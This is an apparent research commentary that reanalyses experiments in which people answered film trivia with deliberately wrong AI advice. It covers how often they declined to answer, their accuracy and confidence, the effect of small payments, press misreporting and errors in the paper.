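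The rule counts only people who give no answer as suspending judgment. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, note that people also control how general an answer to give. Someone who is unsure what Monica drives can type "a car", which counts as an answer under the coding rule and as correct under the answer key. Participants with AI saw the name of a particular car, so they had less reason to be vague. If they gave fewer vague answers, AI made people less cautious in a way that judgment suspension doesn't measure.

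Blanks and random typing create the opposite problem, because they may come from people who are bored rather than unsure. A bored participant with AI could copy its reply instead, so part of the fall in judgment suspension may come from people who never considered the question. The paper doesn't report how many declined answers were blank or random and how many admitted ignorance in words, though anyone with the released data could count them.

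Marcoccia and colleagues report that the two coders agreed almost completely, though they give no figure. They attribute the few disagreements, which the coders settled by discussion, to slips by one coder. They had also planned to check the coding with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the check because both proved unreliable at the task. It would have been useful to know what the models got wrong, since telling "I don't know" from a tentative answer such as "green?" sounds easy.

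The paper also doesn't report whether the coders knew each participant's condition. Researchers often hide this from coders, because someone who expects AI to suppress "I don't know" may interpret ambiguous responses to fit that expectation. The effect here is too large for such bias to matter much. In Study 1b, each group gave roughly 930 responses and the rates of judgment suspension differed by 41 percentage points, so biased coders would have had to misclassify about 380 responses to produce the whole difference.

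Two authors also scored the answers in Studies 2 to 4 as right or wrong. A participant's score is the share of all six questions that they got right, so "I don't know" lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. Koriat and Goldsmith call this kind of score "quantity" and use "accuracy" only for the share of *given* answers that are right. People can raise their accuracy in this sense by declining to answer when they are unsure.

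The AI group does worse relative to the baseline group on the second score, which counts only the questions participants answered. Without stakes, baseline participants in Studies 2 to 4 got 27.5% of all questions right and declined to answer about 28%, so about 38% of the answers they gave were right (0.275 / 0.72). Participants with AI answered nearly every question, so their figure rises only from 9.2% to 9.3%. Their score out of six was about a third of the baseline group's, and their answers were right about a quarter as often.

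### How often people declined

The table covers only participants without stakes, including everyone in Studies 1a and 1b. The last two columns are calculated from the averages that Marcoccia and colleagues report.

| Study | Declined, baseline | Declined, AI | Difference in percentage points | Fall relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 35.7% | 6.4% | 29.3 | 82% |
| 1b | 43.6% | 2.6% | 41.0 | 94% |
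| 2 | 17.3% | 1.4% | 15.9 | 92% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 1.7% | 30.0 | 95% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 1.2% | 33.3 | 97% |

Each of these differences is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. In Study 1b, baseline participants declined an average of 2.6 of the six questions, and participants with AI declined about 0.2. The relative fall is smallest in Study 1a, where about a tenth of the requests to the live model failed. Stakes made people decline somewhat more often in some groups, but the gap between the AI and baseline conditions remained wide.

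These percentages are shares of questions, averaged over participants, so 44% doesn't mean that 44% of people admitted ignorance. If the two groups in Study 1b were about equal in size, the test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points among baseline participants. It would have been only about 20 points if every participant had a 44% chance of declining each question, independently of the others. Many participants must therefore have declined most of the questions, while many others declined few or none.

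AI can't reduce how often people decline to answer if they would have answered every question anyway. Much of the effect must therefore come from people who would have left most of the six questions unanswered. Some of them had presumably seen none of the films. Others may have been the bored participants who left boxes empty, which is another reason to count the blanks separately.

### The low baseline in Study 2

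Baseline participants in Study 2 declined to answer only 17% of the questions, about half the next lowest rate. Study 2 was also the only experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged people to guess, so they dropped them from Study 3.

This could happen because a rating gives people another way to express doubt. Someone with a faint hunch that the turtle is green can type "green" and give it 10 out of 100, which expresses much the same doubt as "I don't know". Without a rating, they would have to either type "green" or keep the hunch to themselves. Someone who writes "I don't know" is then asked how confident they are about that, which is an odd question.

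In Study 3, without the ratings, the baseline rate rose to 32%. Study 3 also added reminders of the payment rule, but only for participants with stakes, so the reminders can't explain a rise among people without stakes. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the rates differ by 14 percentage points, with about 200 people in each group. Prolific may have supplied different kinds of people for the two studies, but all four experiments without ratings had baselines above 30%, so removing the ratings is the most likely cause.

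The second experiment in an older study by Koriat and Goldsmith complicates this a little. Thirty students took the same quiz twice, once having to answer every question and rate each answer, and once with the option to decline. Students who did the compulsory round first were more selective when they could decline, though the difference was clear only for misleading questions. However, they had given and rated all their answers before they could decline any, whereas in Study 2 the rating came straight after each answer, when it could take the place of "I don't know".

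The low baseline also explains why the effect in Study 2 looks small. AI could reduce the 17% rate by at most 17 percentage points, and the actual reduction was 16. In relative terms, this was about as large as in the other experiments.

### What the confidence ratings show

After each question in Study 2, participants answered "How confident are you about your answer?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

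| | Baseline | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stakes | 29.6 | 75.9 | 46.4 |
| With stakes | 37.7 | 73.5 | 35.9 |

The confidence figures are averages on the scale, so 75.9 doesn't mean that 76% of people were confident. Without stakes, confidence was about 2.6 times as high with AI as without it. With stakes, it was about 1.9 times as high, which fits the abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled".

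Stakes raised baseline participants' confidence by about 8 points but made no clear difference to the confidence of those with AI. The interaction was −10.5 points (*p* = 0.006), so AI raised confidence less when money was involved. Part of the baseline group's extra confidence was justified, because they also got more questions right with stakes (33% against 28%). They may have tried harder or looked some answers up.

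The paper doesn't explain how its averages treat "I don't know" responses. Someone who gives that response might rate their confidence at 0 because they have no answer, or at 100 because they are certain they don't know. If everyone chose 0 and the authors included those ratings, the baseline group's average confidence in real answers would be about 36 (29.6 / 0.827), still about 41 points below the AI group's. If some people chose 100, the average for real answers would be lower and the gap wider.

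The confidence analysis also leaves out 13 people with missing ratings. The sample sizes implied by the statistical tests show that all 13 were in the baseline condition, four without stakes and nine with stakes. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if they were the least confident people, but there were too few to matter. If the four without stakes had rated everything at 0, the baseline average would have been 29.0 instead of 29.6.

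If the confidence ratings are read as estimated chances of being right, baseline participants without stakes judged themselves well. Their confidence averaged 29.6, and they answered 28% of questions correctly. Participants with AI averaged 75.9 but got 10% right. They were badly overconfident about these answers, but they might not have been with a better model. Scored against the answer key, the printed replies of three leading commercial assistants were acceptable in 13 or 14 of 18 cases (72% or 78%), so a confidence of 76 would have been about right for advice from one of them. The match is probably a coincidence, but people can be overconfident because they misjudge a source as well as because they misjudge themselves.

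The averages also can't show whether people's confidence helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith call this ability resolution and distinguish it from having the right level of confidence overall. A student who rates every answer at 50% and gets half of them right has the right overall level but no resolution, so the ratings can't help the student decide which answers to withhold. Comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers in the released data would show whether AI reduced resolution or only raised everyone's ratings.

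### Where the figures in the press come from

The Next Web reported that with AI, willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in the organisation's online monitor of AI incidents, repeats the first two pairs and adds that confidence more than doubled. The figures come from three different sets of participants, though readers would naturally assume that one group showed all three changes.

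| | Figures in the press | Source | Study 2 alone, without stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 44% to 3% | Study 1b | 17% to 1% |
| Questions answered correctly | 27% to 9% | Studies 2 to 4 combined, without stakes | 28% to 10% |
| Average confidence | 30 to 76 | Study 2, without stakes | 30 to 76 |

Only Study 2 measured all three outcomes, so its figures are the ones to quote together. They still show a large effect, but from a much lower baseline rate of "I don't know" answers. The 44% baseline is the highest of the five, and the simple average across the five experiments fell from 33% to 3%.

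The Next Web also wrote that payment raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%. The 3% appears to come from the AI group in Study 1b, which was not paid for accuracy, and the 8% from the AI group with stakes in Study 3. Within Study 3, the rise was from 2% to 8%.

The AI group in Study 1b includes everyone who could ask for advice, whether or not they asked for it or followed it. The OECD entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", instead describes the figures as results for people who "relied on" AI answers.

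### A lower threshold or higher confidence

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person answers a question if their judged chance of being right (*p*) reaches a threshold (*c*). Koriat and Goldsmith call judging *p* "monitoring" and using it to decide whether to answer "control". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold, and that this could explain both the fall in "I don't know" answers and the rise in confidence.

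The first half of that is possible, but a lower threshold can't by itself explain the second. Suppose that someone has an answer in mind that they think is 20% likely to be right, and a threshold of 40%. Without AI, they decline. There are at least three ways in which AI could lead them to answer:

| What the AI changes | *p* | *c* | Do they answer? | Confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | No | – |
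| Confidence only | 75 | 40 | Yes | 75 |
| Threshold only | 20 | 10 | Yes | 20 |
| Both | 75 | 10 | Yes | 75 |

If AI only lowered the threshold *c*, people would give more answers that they doubt, and the average confidence of their answers should fall. In Study 2 it rose by 46 points, so AI must have raised *p*. We can't tell from these results whether AI also lowered *c*, because the second and fourth rows of the table produce the same answer and the same rating.

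The simpler explanation is that only confidence changed. Baseline participants in Study 2 answered 83% of the questions with an average confidence of about 30, so most of them can't have had a high threshold for answering. They also had nothing to lose by guessing. Confidence in the seventies would have exceeded almost any threshold the baseline group used, so AI wouldn't have needed to lower it.

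Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment shows that a question can mislead people about *p* without changing *c* much. They mixed ordinary questions with misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On the misleading questions, students' average confidence was 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. On the ordinary ones, the figures were 31% and 28%. The estimated thresholds were similar, at 63% for misleading questions and 68% for ordinary ones, so students were about as cautious with both. But because their confidence was misplaced on the misleading questions, only 21% of the answers they chose to give to those questions were right when they could decline, compared with 75% for ordinary questions.

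Wrong AI advice may work in much the same way, by supplying a false answer that seems right. Even Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's emphasis on fluency fits this account. Koriat and Goldsmith cite a 1993 study by Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay, in which people who had seen possible answers in advance thought of them more easily, and this ease raised their confidence (*p*) in those answers, whether they were right or wrong.

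A lower threshold for answering remains possible. People rated their confidence after typing an answer, and committing to it may have made them feel surer. In that case, some of the 46 points would be a result of answering rather than a reason for it. The ratings also come from the one experiment in which people seldom declined to answer, so the threshold could have mattered more in the other four.

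Other research suggests that thresholds can also move in the opposite direction when outside information is available. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* describes a 2015 experiment in which about 100 people answered general-knowledge questions with and without internet access. With access, they were about 5% more likely to say that they didn't know. In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, the psychologist Evan Risko explains that participants with access who said they didn't know then had to look up the answer. Because declining led to the right answer, they had good reason to demand more certainty before relying on memory. In the film experiments, participants could read the AI's answer before deciding, and declining gave them no further information.

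### An analysis that could separate the two

The two explanations make different predictions about people who are equally confident. If AI only raises confidence, then someone with AI who gives an answer a 40% chance of being right should be as likely to submit it as someone without AI who gives their answer the same chance. If AI lowers the threshold, the person with AI should be more likely to submit it. A regression could test this:

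log-odds of answering = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · *p* + *β*₂ · AI

Here *p* is the confidence rating, and AI is 1 if advice is available and 0 if not. The threshold is the rating at which a person is as likely to answer as to decline. AI advice lowers it by *β*₂ / *β*₁ points. If *β*₂ is zero, advice affects answering only through confidence. For example, with invented values of 0.1 per point of confidence for *β*₁ and 2 for *β*₂, advice lowers the threshold by 20 points.

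The data from Study 2 aren't enough for this, because a person who typed "I don't know" never recorded the answer they were holding back. The regression needs a best guess and a rating for every question, including those that people would rather decline. Koriat and Goldsmith collected both in their first experiment, in which 71 students answered 60 questions, guessing where necessary, and rated the chance that each answer was right. The students then retook the test with the option to decline, and won or lost money according to their answers.

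For each student, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the answers given in the second round from those withheld. These thresholds fitted 92% of the decisions. Students were more cautious when the penalty for a mistake was larger. The average threshold was 61% when the penalty equalled the reward for a right answer, and 84% when it was ten times the reward. *No Special K!* (2007) treats the same kind of decision with signal detection theory, a mathematical method that separately measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to commit to an answer.

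In an AI version, participants could see the advice, give a best guess and a rating, and only then choose whether to submit the guess. Baseline participants would follow the same steps without the advice. Asking for ratings might change how often people decline, as it probably did in Study 2, but it would do so in both groups.

Comparing people at equal confidence would still be difficult. If most ratings with AI are above 70 and most without it are below 40, there are few equally confident people to compare. Adding some easy questions would produce more high ratings in the baseline group, and adding advice that sounds unsure would produce more low ratings in the AI group. The comparison would also lose some of the protection of random assignment, because a baseline participant who is 70% sure has probably seen the film, while an AI participant who is 70% sure may never have heard of it.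 Recording who had seen each film would help. The study would also need many more than six questions per person to estimate each person's threshold.

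## Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones

In half the groups in Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants $0.10 for a right answer, charged them $0.10 for a wrong one and gave them nothing for declining to answer. In each study, one of the two groups with these stakes had no AI to consult, so the results also show how people respond to the same payments without advice.

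### When an answer is worth giving

A participant whose answer has a chance *p* of being right can expect to earn

10 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

by giving it, and nothing by declining. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.5. Someone who gives their answer a 40% chance should decline, because answering would cost them 2 cents on average, and someone who gives it a 60% chance should answer.

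The paper doesn't report what participants earned, but its averages can be used to calculate average earnings. In Study 2, baseline participants with stakes got 33.4% of the questions right, declined 21.1%, and got the other 45.5% wrong. Over six questions, that comes to 60 × (0.334 − 0.455), or about minus 7 cents. Participants with AI and stakes got 17.3% right and 80.9% wrong, or about minus 38 cents. Anyone who left all six boxes blank would have finished with zero, which is more than the average in either group.

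The same calculation for the groups without stakes shows what they would have earned if the rule had applied. All figures are average cents per person.

| Study | Baseline, no stakes | Baseline, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −17 | −7 | −47 | −38 |
| 3 | −8 | −3 | −46 | −36 |
| 4 | −7 | −4 | −51 | −39 |

Stakes improved results in every comparison, and in Studies 3 and 4 they helped people with AI more than people without it. But a person who copied every AI reply would lose 47 to 53 cents on average, and the AI groups with stakes did only somewhat better.

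Participants with AI probably didn't expect to lose money. In Study 2, their average confidence with stakes was 73.5. If they meant that as the chance of being right, they expected to gain almost 5 cents per answer, or about 28 cents in all. Their estimate was mistaken, but given that estimate they were right to answer, and the payment rule gave them no reason to stop.

The baseline participants' behavior is harder to explain. Their confidence with stakes averaged 37.7, and even if they rated every "I don't know" 0, the average for real answers would be only about 48. So they must have thought many of their answers were more likely wrong than right, and the rule made such answers unprofitable to give. Perhaps they enjoyed guessing, hadn't worked out the break-even point, or didn't care about 10 cents.

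### The prediction that failed

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro predicted a negative interaction between AI and stakes because they thought the appeal of a fluent answer might outweigh the incentive not to answer.

The interaction was −3.4 percentage points in Study 2 (*p* = 0.312), −2.8 in Study 3 (*p* = 0.506) and +1.2 in Study 4 (*p* = 0.784). The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there is no real interaction. All three values are well above 0.05, the cutoff researchers usually use.

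Each experiment was too small to measure an interaction of this size well. Combining the three estimates, weighted by their precision, gives −2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +2.4. Stakes raised judgment suspension in the baseline groups by about 6 points on average, so AI could have reduced that effect somewhat without these experiments detecting it. But AI did not cancel the effect in Studies 3 and 4, where stakes also raised suspension by about 6 points among people with AI (*p* < 0.001 in both).

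The authors conclude that AI and stakes acted "largely independently". That is true in percentage points, but not in relative terms. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining from 31.7% to 40.7% in the baseline condition, an increase of just over a quarter. With AI, the rate more than quadrupled, from 1.7% to 7.8%. Stakes therefore had a much larger relative effect on people with AI, which is the opposite of the prediction. I would not make much of this, because relative changes from a rate near zero tend to look large, but it does mean that the hypothesis isn't supported on either scale.

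The authors also preregistered a secondary hypothesis, that stakes would make people decline more often when they had no AI. That rate rose in all three experiments, but significantly only in Study 3 (*p* = 0.022, against 0.253 in Study 2 and 0.238 in Study 4). Combining the three gives a rise of 5.6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 10, so the hypothesis is probably right.

### What the payments changed

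Each cell in the table gives the figure without stakes, then with stakes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (*p* < 0.05).

| Outcome | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, baseline | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41%* | 35% → 39% |
| Declined, AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8%* | 1% → 7%* |
| Right, baseline | 28% → 33%* | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Right, AI | 10% → 17%* | 11% → 16%* | 7% → 14%* |
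| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93* | 5.27 → 4.53* | Advice always shown |

The authors preregistered hypotheses about only one outcome in the table, judgment suspension, and the paper's list of measures doesn't mention requests for advice. Exploratory results deserve more suspicion, because researchers who look at many outcomes will find some differences by chance. But the main exploratory results here recurred across experiments. Accuracy with AI rose in all three (*p* ≤ 0.002 each time), and requests for advice fell in both experiments where participants could make them.

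The evidence that stakes improved accuracy *more* with AI than without it is weaker. The extra improvement was 1.5 points in Study 2 (*p* = 0.576), 6.3 in Study 3 (*p* = 0.026) and 7.2 in Study 4 (*p* = 0.011). A combined estimate of about 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but Study 2 alone gave no clear evidence of a difference.

In Study 2, stakes barely changed how often people with AI declined to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, which reminded participants of the payment rule on every question, stakes raised that rate by about 6 percentage points. The reminders may explain the difference, but those studies also left out the confidence ratings.

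In Study 3, the share of wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 32.4% with stakes, while the share of right answers stayed about the same. The row for baseline accuracy does not show this improvement. Nearly all the extra "I don't know" responses therefore replaced answers that would have been wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith's account of memory predicts this selective withholding in people who have some idea of what they know.

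With AI, wrong answers fell by about 12 points in Study 3 and 13 in Study 4. In both studies, right answers made up for roughly half of the drop and "I don't know" for the other half. In Study 2, right answers made up for almost all of the drop.

Marcoccia and colleagues say money "partly" corrects the loss of judgment suspension, which is fair when the paid AI group is compared with the unpaid one. But the gap in judgment suspension between the AI and baseline conditions did not shrink much in any experiment, because stakes made baseline participants decline to answer more often too. With stakes, that gap went from 16 to 19 points in Study 2, from 30 to 33 in Study 3 and from 33 to 32 in Study 4. Money narrowed the accuracy gap from 17 to 11 points in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4, but hardly changed it in Study 2.

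### Answering against the advice on screen

Stakes could have raised accuracy with AI either by leading participants to ask for advice less often or by changing how they answered after seeing it.

Asking the AI less often can explain only part of the rise in accuracy, unless people were very good at choosing when not to ask. In Study 2, stakes reduced requests by about 8 per 100 questions. If participants would have got 8% of those questions right by copying the AI, and instead got 33% right, like the baseline group with stakes, their overall accuracy would have risen by about 2 percentage points. It rose by 7. To produce the whole rise, they would have had to get nearly all of the questions they stopped asking about right.

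Study 4 rules out this explanation because the advice appeared with every question, so participants could not ask for it less often. Stakes still doubled their accuracy, from 7% to 14%. The authors conclude that stakes made people more likely to override the advice. Some may have read it and rejected it, and others may have ignored it and answered for themselves.

The accuracy figures in Study 4 allow a rough estimate of how often people overrode the advice. Suppose that copied answers were right 5.6% of the time, the lower of the two estimates for someone who always copies, and that people who overrode the advice were right as often as baseline participants who gave an answer (41% without stakes and 45% with them). Then people overrode the advice on about 5% of questions without stakes and 23% with them. On this estimate, participants with stakes still copied the AI on about 70% of questions.

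The paper doesn't report how often typed answers matched the displayed ones, so it infers from accuracy that stakes led people to "follow" advice less. The inference is good in Study 4, although accuracy could also have risen without anyone rejecting the advice. Someone with money at risk might shorten the AI's "Fiat 500" to "a car", which the answer key accepts, to be safe. But for this to explain the whole rise, more than two in five participants would have had to switch to the vaguer answer because of the stakes, which seems too many.

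### Whether participants looked the answers up

The authors didn't record whether participants looked up answers, so some who stood to lose 10 cents may have searched the web or asked a better chatbot. In that case, the rise in accuracy would show that they trusted *this* advice less, but not that they relied on their own judgment instead. Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" depends on participants having used their own judgment.

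If the stakes led about 9% of the AI group to put all six questions to a commercial assistant, and each of them got five right, that would account for the entire rise in Study 4.

That share is plausible. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs that participants had used a language model to write their answers. They estimated that under 10% had done so on Prolific, against more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website where people do small paid tasks. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in one laboratory's online studies, up to 45% of submissions contained responses that evidently came from a language model. Neither estimate transfers directly to the film experiments, because a chatbot saves effort on writing a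 paragraph of opinion but not on typing "green". The estimates also don't show how much a payment for accuracy increases the use of language models.

*A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* offers a counterargument. Its researchers recruited on Mechanical Turk and were fairly confident that people paid by the job would not spend extra time searching for answers. That makes sense for the groups without stakes, who gained nothing by being right. But with stakes, a participant who spent half a minute finding the right answer to a question they would otherwise have left blank would earn 10 cents, or $12 an hour.

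The best evidence comes from the baseline groups, who had no AI but had the same money at stake and could open the same search engines. If 9% of them had looked everything up because of the stakes, with the same success, their accuracy would have risen by about 5 points. It did not rise in Study 4, and it fell by 1 point in Study 3. The margin of error in both studies is about 4.5 points either way, so a 5-point rise is hard to reconcile with either result, especially Study 3's.

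In Study 2, by contrast, stakes raised baseline accuracy from 27.6% to 33.4%, about what this amount of searching would produce. Effort alone might produce a similar rise. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia surveyed more than 1,200 Americans, paying some for correct answers and giving others extra time. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%, compared with a relative rise of 21% in Study 2. Thinking harder could help someone recall a half-remembered football shirt, but it is unclear why it would help in Study 2 and not in the other two experiments.

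One weakness of the comparison with the baseline groups is that AI advice may itself prompt people to look up the answer. Someone who vaguely remembers a green turtle and reads that it is grey has a specific doubt to settle, while a baseline participant with no idea can decline to answer without penalty. Lookups could therefore have been more common with AI than without it, and the published results don't rule this out. I still think most of the rise in Studies 3 and 4 is more likely to have come from participants overriding the AI from memory or by guessing. The answer key was so lenient that they could do better than the AI without outside help. For example, a person who ignored "falcon" and guessed "a cat" got the point.

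A future version could measure lookups directly. Xu and Malkin recorded when participants switched browser tabs and what they typed and pasted. Pasting was one of their more useful signals for long answers, but people can easily retype a one-word answer about a film, so tab switches would matter more here. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes a six-question test on politics and government in which researchers asked participants not to use a search engine. They recorded who left the survey window and afterwards asked participants whether they had searched. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.15), so neither is a dependable count of lookups. People leave a survey to read their email, and some who search may not admit it.

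Simply asking participants not to use AI might work better. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants, they found no sign that any of them used it. Researchers could make the same request of all four groups and see whether stakes still raise accuracy.

### How much ten cents can show

Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro call these incentives modest and say that larger or reputational stakes might close more of the gap. We can't infer from such small payments how a doctor or an accountant would treat AI advice when a mistake could get them fired. Shaw and Nave, whose 2026 experiments the authors cite as the closest to their own, also found that incentives did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong AI answers.

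However, the sums were not small compared with the base pay of £0.30, or roughly 40 US cents. The average loss of 36 to 39 cents with AI would have used up nearly all of it. The paper doesn't explain what happened to people whose total was negative. If the authors really deducted the losses, many participants worked for almost nothing.

If totals below zero counted as zero, and participants knew or guessed this, the payment rule worked quite differently. A participant with a 20% chance on each question would expect to lose 36 cents by answering all six under the rule as stated. With the floor, they would expect to gain about 0.4 cents, because they would keep any net winnings and pay nothing for a net loss. Someone with no winnings to lose could never do worse by guessing than by leaving every box blank. Participants declined to answer more often with stakes, which suggests that at least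 some took the penalty seriously, but doubts about it could have weakened the effect.

Larger sums might make participants think harder or check the advice. They would not change the break-even point, which stays at 50% whether the gain and the loss are both 10 cents or both $100. A participant who believes the AI is 75% likely to be right should answer in either case. If the gain for a right answer is *G* and the loss for a wrong one is *L*, the break-even point is

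*L* / (*G* + *L*)

so researchers who want to give trusting participants a reason to decline have to raise the penalty relative to the reward. With a gain of 10 cents and a loss of 30, the break-even point is 75%, just above the average confidence of the AI group with stakes in Study 2. With a loss of $1, it is 91%. If participants with AI still answered nearly everything under that rule, while reporting confidence in the seventies, it would be much better evidence that they were ignoring their own doubts. Under the rule that the authors used, someone who trusted the AI and someone who gave no thought to the risk would both have answered.

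### Slips in the paper

The paper contains several reporting errors about stakes. The account of Study 4 ends with the claim that incentives increased accuracy specifically when AI advice was "unavailable". But the tables and the sentences just before that claim show that accuracy doubled with incentives when AI advice was available and did not change when it wasn't.

The interaction on judgment suspension in Study 2 has a *p* of 0.312 in the results and the supplement, but 0.274 in a later summary of the three experiments. Neither value supports the prediction. The test statistic for Study 4 is also 0.274, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

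Some sample sizes in the supplement are also wrong. The table of judgment suspension in Study 2 gives 831 people, the number before the authors removed duplicates. The table of accuracy in Study 4 gives 876, which matches neither the 879 complete responses nor the 853 people analysed. The statistical tests in both tables imply the correct sample sizes, so these errors are probably only in the notes under the tables, unlike the error in the accuracy table for Study 3.

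The paper is also wrong to state that accuracy was the only outcome on which AI and stakes interacted, since they also interacted on confidence in Study 2. None of these slips changes a conclusion about judgment suspension or accuracy, but a reader who saw only the sentence about "unavailable" advice would think money had the opposite effect.

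## What deliberately wrong advice shows about reliance

Participants with access to AI advice got far fewer film questions right than those without it. The table gives the results for the groups without stakes.

| Study | Right, baseline | Right, AI | Difference in percentage points | Expected from full copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6% | 10.0% | 17.6 | 7.6% to 12.7% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 10.5% | 17.3 | 8.3% to 13.1% |
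| 4 | 27.1% | 7.2% | 19.9 | 5.6% to 11.1% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the expected score if participants had copied every reply they saw and done as well as the baseline group on the questions where they didn't ask for one. It is a range because it's unclear whether the stored answer about a white uniform counts as right. All three actual scores fall inside the range.

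So participants in the AI groups scored about as badly as they would have by typing the AI's answers. This doesn't prove that they copied, but they would have scored well above 10% if many of them had kept answering for themselves, since baseline participants got more than a quarter of the questions right from memory and guesswork.

### How the advice fixed the size of the fall

The size of the fall in accuracy comes mostly from the study's design, although how closely people followed the advice is a finding about their behavior. The authors chose questions that people without AI would answer correctly about 27% of the time, and advice that was right 6% to 11% of the time. If everyone copied this advice on every question, accuracy would fall by 16 to 22 points, and the actual fall was 17 to 20 points.

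A simple formula shows what better advice might have done:

share correct = *f* · *q* + (1 − *f*) · *r*

Here *f* is the share of questions on which people follow the advice, *q* is the share of the advice that is right, and *r* is the share they get right when they answer for themselves. For Study 4 without stakes, a rough estimate is 95% for *f* and 41% for *r*. If the AI had been right 75% of the time, about as often as the three commercial assistants, and participants had followed it just as closely, they would have got 73% of the questions right, nearly three times the baseline. Advice that was right 26% of the time would have left accuracy at the baseline.

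Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right about reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. The Next Web's headline, that AI advice made people "three times less accurate", is therefore true of these six questions and this model, but it isn't an estimate of AI's general effect on accuracy.

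### Where the extra wrong answers came from

The accuracy score also leaves out much of what changed, because it treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike. Here are all the responses in Study 4 without stakes:

| Response | Baseline | AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 34.5% | 1.2% | −33.3 |
| Right | 27.1% | 7.2% | −19.9 |
| Wrong | 38.4% | 91.6% | +53.2 |

Wrong answers rose by 53 percentage points, while "I don't know" responses fell by 33 and right answers by 20. The average participant got 2.3 of the six questions wrong without AI and 5.5 wrong with it.

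How much each part matters depends on what a wrong answer costs. These participants had no money at stake, but under the payment rule for the other groups, a wrong answer would have left them 10 cents worse off than an "I don't know" and 20 cents worse off than a right answer. Over six questions, the missing "I don't know" responses would have cost the average participant about 20 cents, and the missing right answers about 24 cents.

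The split was similar in Study 3, where "I don't know" responses fell by 30 points and right answers by 17. In Study 2, "I don't know" responses fell by only 16 points, because baseline participants seldom gave them, and right answers fell by 18.

Comparing the baseline groups in those two studies gives an idea of how much people knew when they declined to answer. In Study 3, they declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 41% wrong. In Study 2, they declined 17%, got 28% right and got 55% wrong, so the additional answers seem to have been nearly all wrong. The two studies recruited different people, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people who write "I don't know" rarely have a right answer to give. Those who copied the AI instead of declining gave a false answer, but probably few of them would have answered correctly without it.

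### Right answers that became wrong

The fall in correct answers is a more direct loss. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the wrong advice led people to make some errors they would otherwise have avoided.

Because participants in Study 4 were randomly assigned, the AI group would have got about 27% of the questions right without the AI's advice, as the baseline group did. With the advice, they got 7% right, a fall of 19.9 percentage points. They answered "I don't know" to only 1.2% of the questions, so at least 18.7 points of the fall must be right answers that became wrong ones. Chance differences between the groups make the fall uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, which is too little to change the conclusion.

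The figure of 20 points is a net one:

fall in right answers = right answers lost − right answers gained

Some participants probably gained from the advice, since someone who had never heard of *Momo* could have scored the point by copying the stored reply that the turtle is green. The true loss is then larger than 20 points, but the experiment can't show exactly how much larger.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates the general problem with a website that tests a new design. If half of the users click under each design, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made one half start clicking and the other half stop. He proves that the share of people who lose a good outcome is at least as large as the net fall in the share with good outcomes. It can't exceed either the share who would have had a good outcome without the change or the share who have a bad outcome with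 it.

For Study 4, these limits mean that the advice made participants lose right answers on 20% to 27% of the questions. The loss was 20% if none of the AI group's right answers were gains, and 27% if all of them were, in which case participants lost every answer they would otherwise have got right. The range is narrow because the AI group had so few right answers. Even at the lower limit, participants lost almost three-quarters of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

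Kallus also shows that dividing the data into subgroups can tighten the limits. Other researchers could use the released data to calculate the limits separately for each question. For instance, if advice raised accuracy on the turtle question and lowered it on the other five, the average across all six would understate the loss.

These limits apply to answers, not to people. A 20% loss could mean that nearly everyone lost about one right answer out of six, or that a third of participants lost three or four each and the rest lost none.

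It is also unclear whether participants knew the correct answers they lost. The authors write that people abandoned these answers, but the answer key was so lenient that some of the answers would have been lucky guesses.

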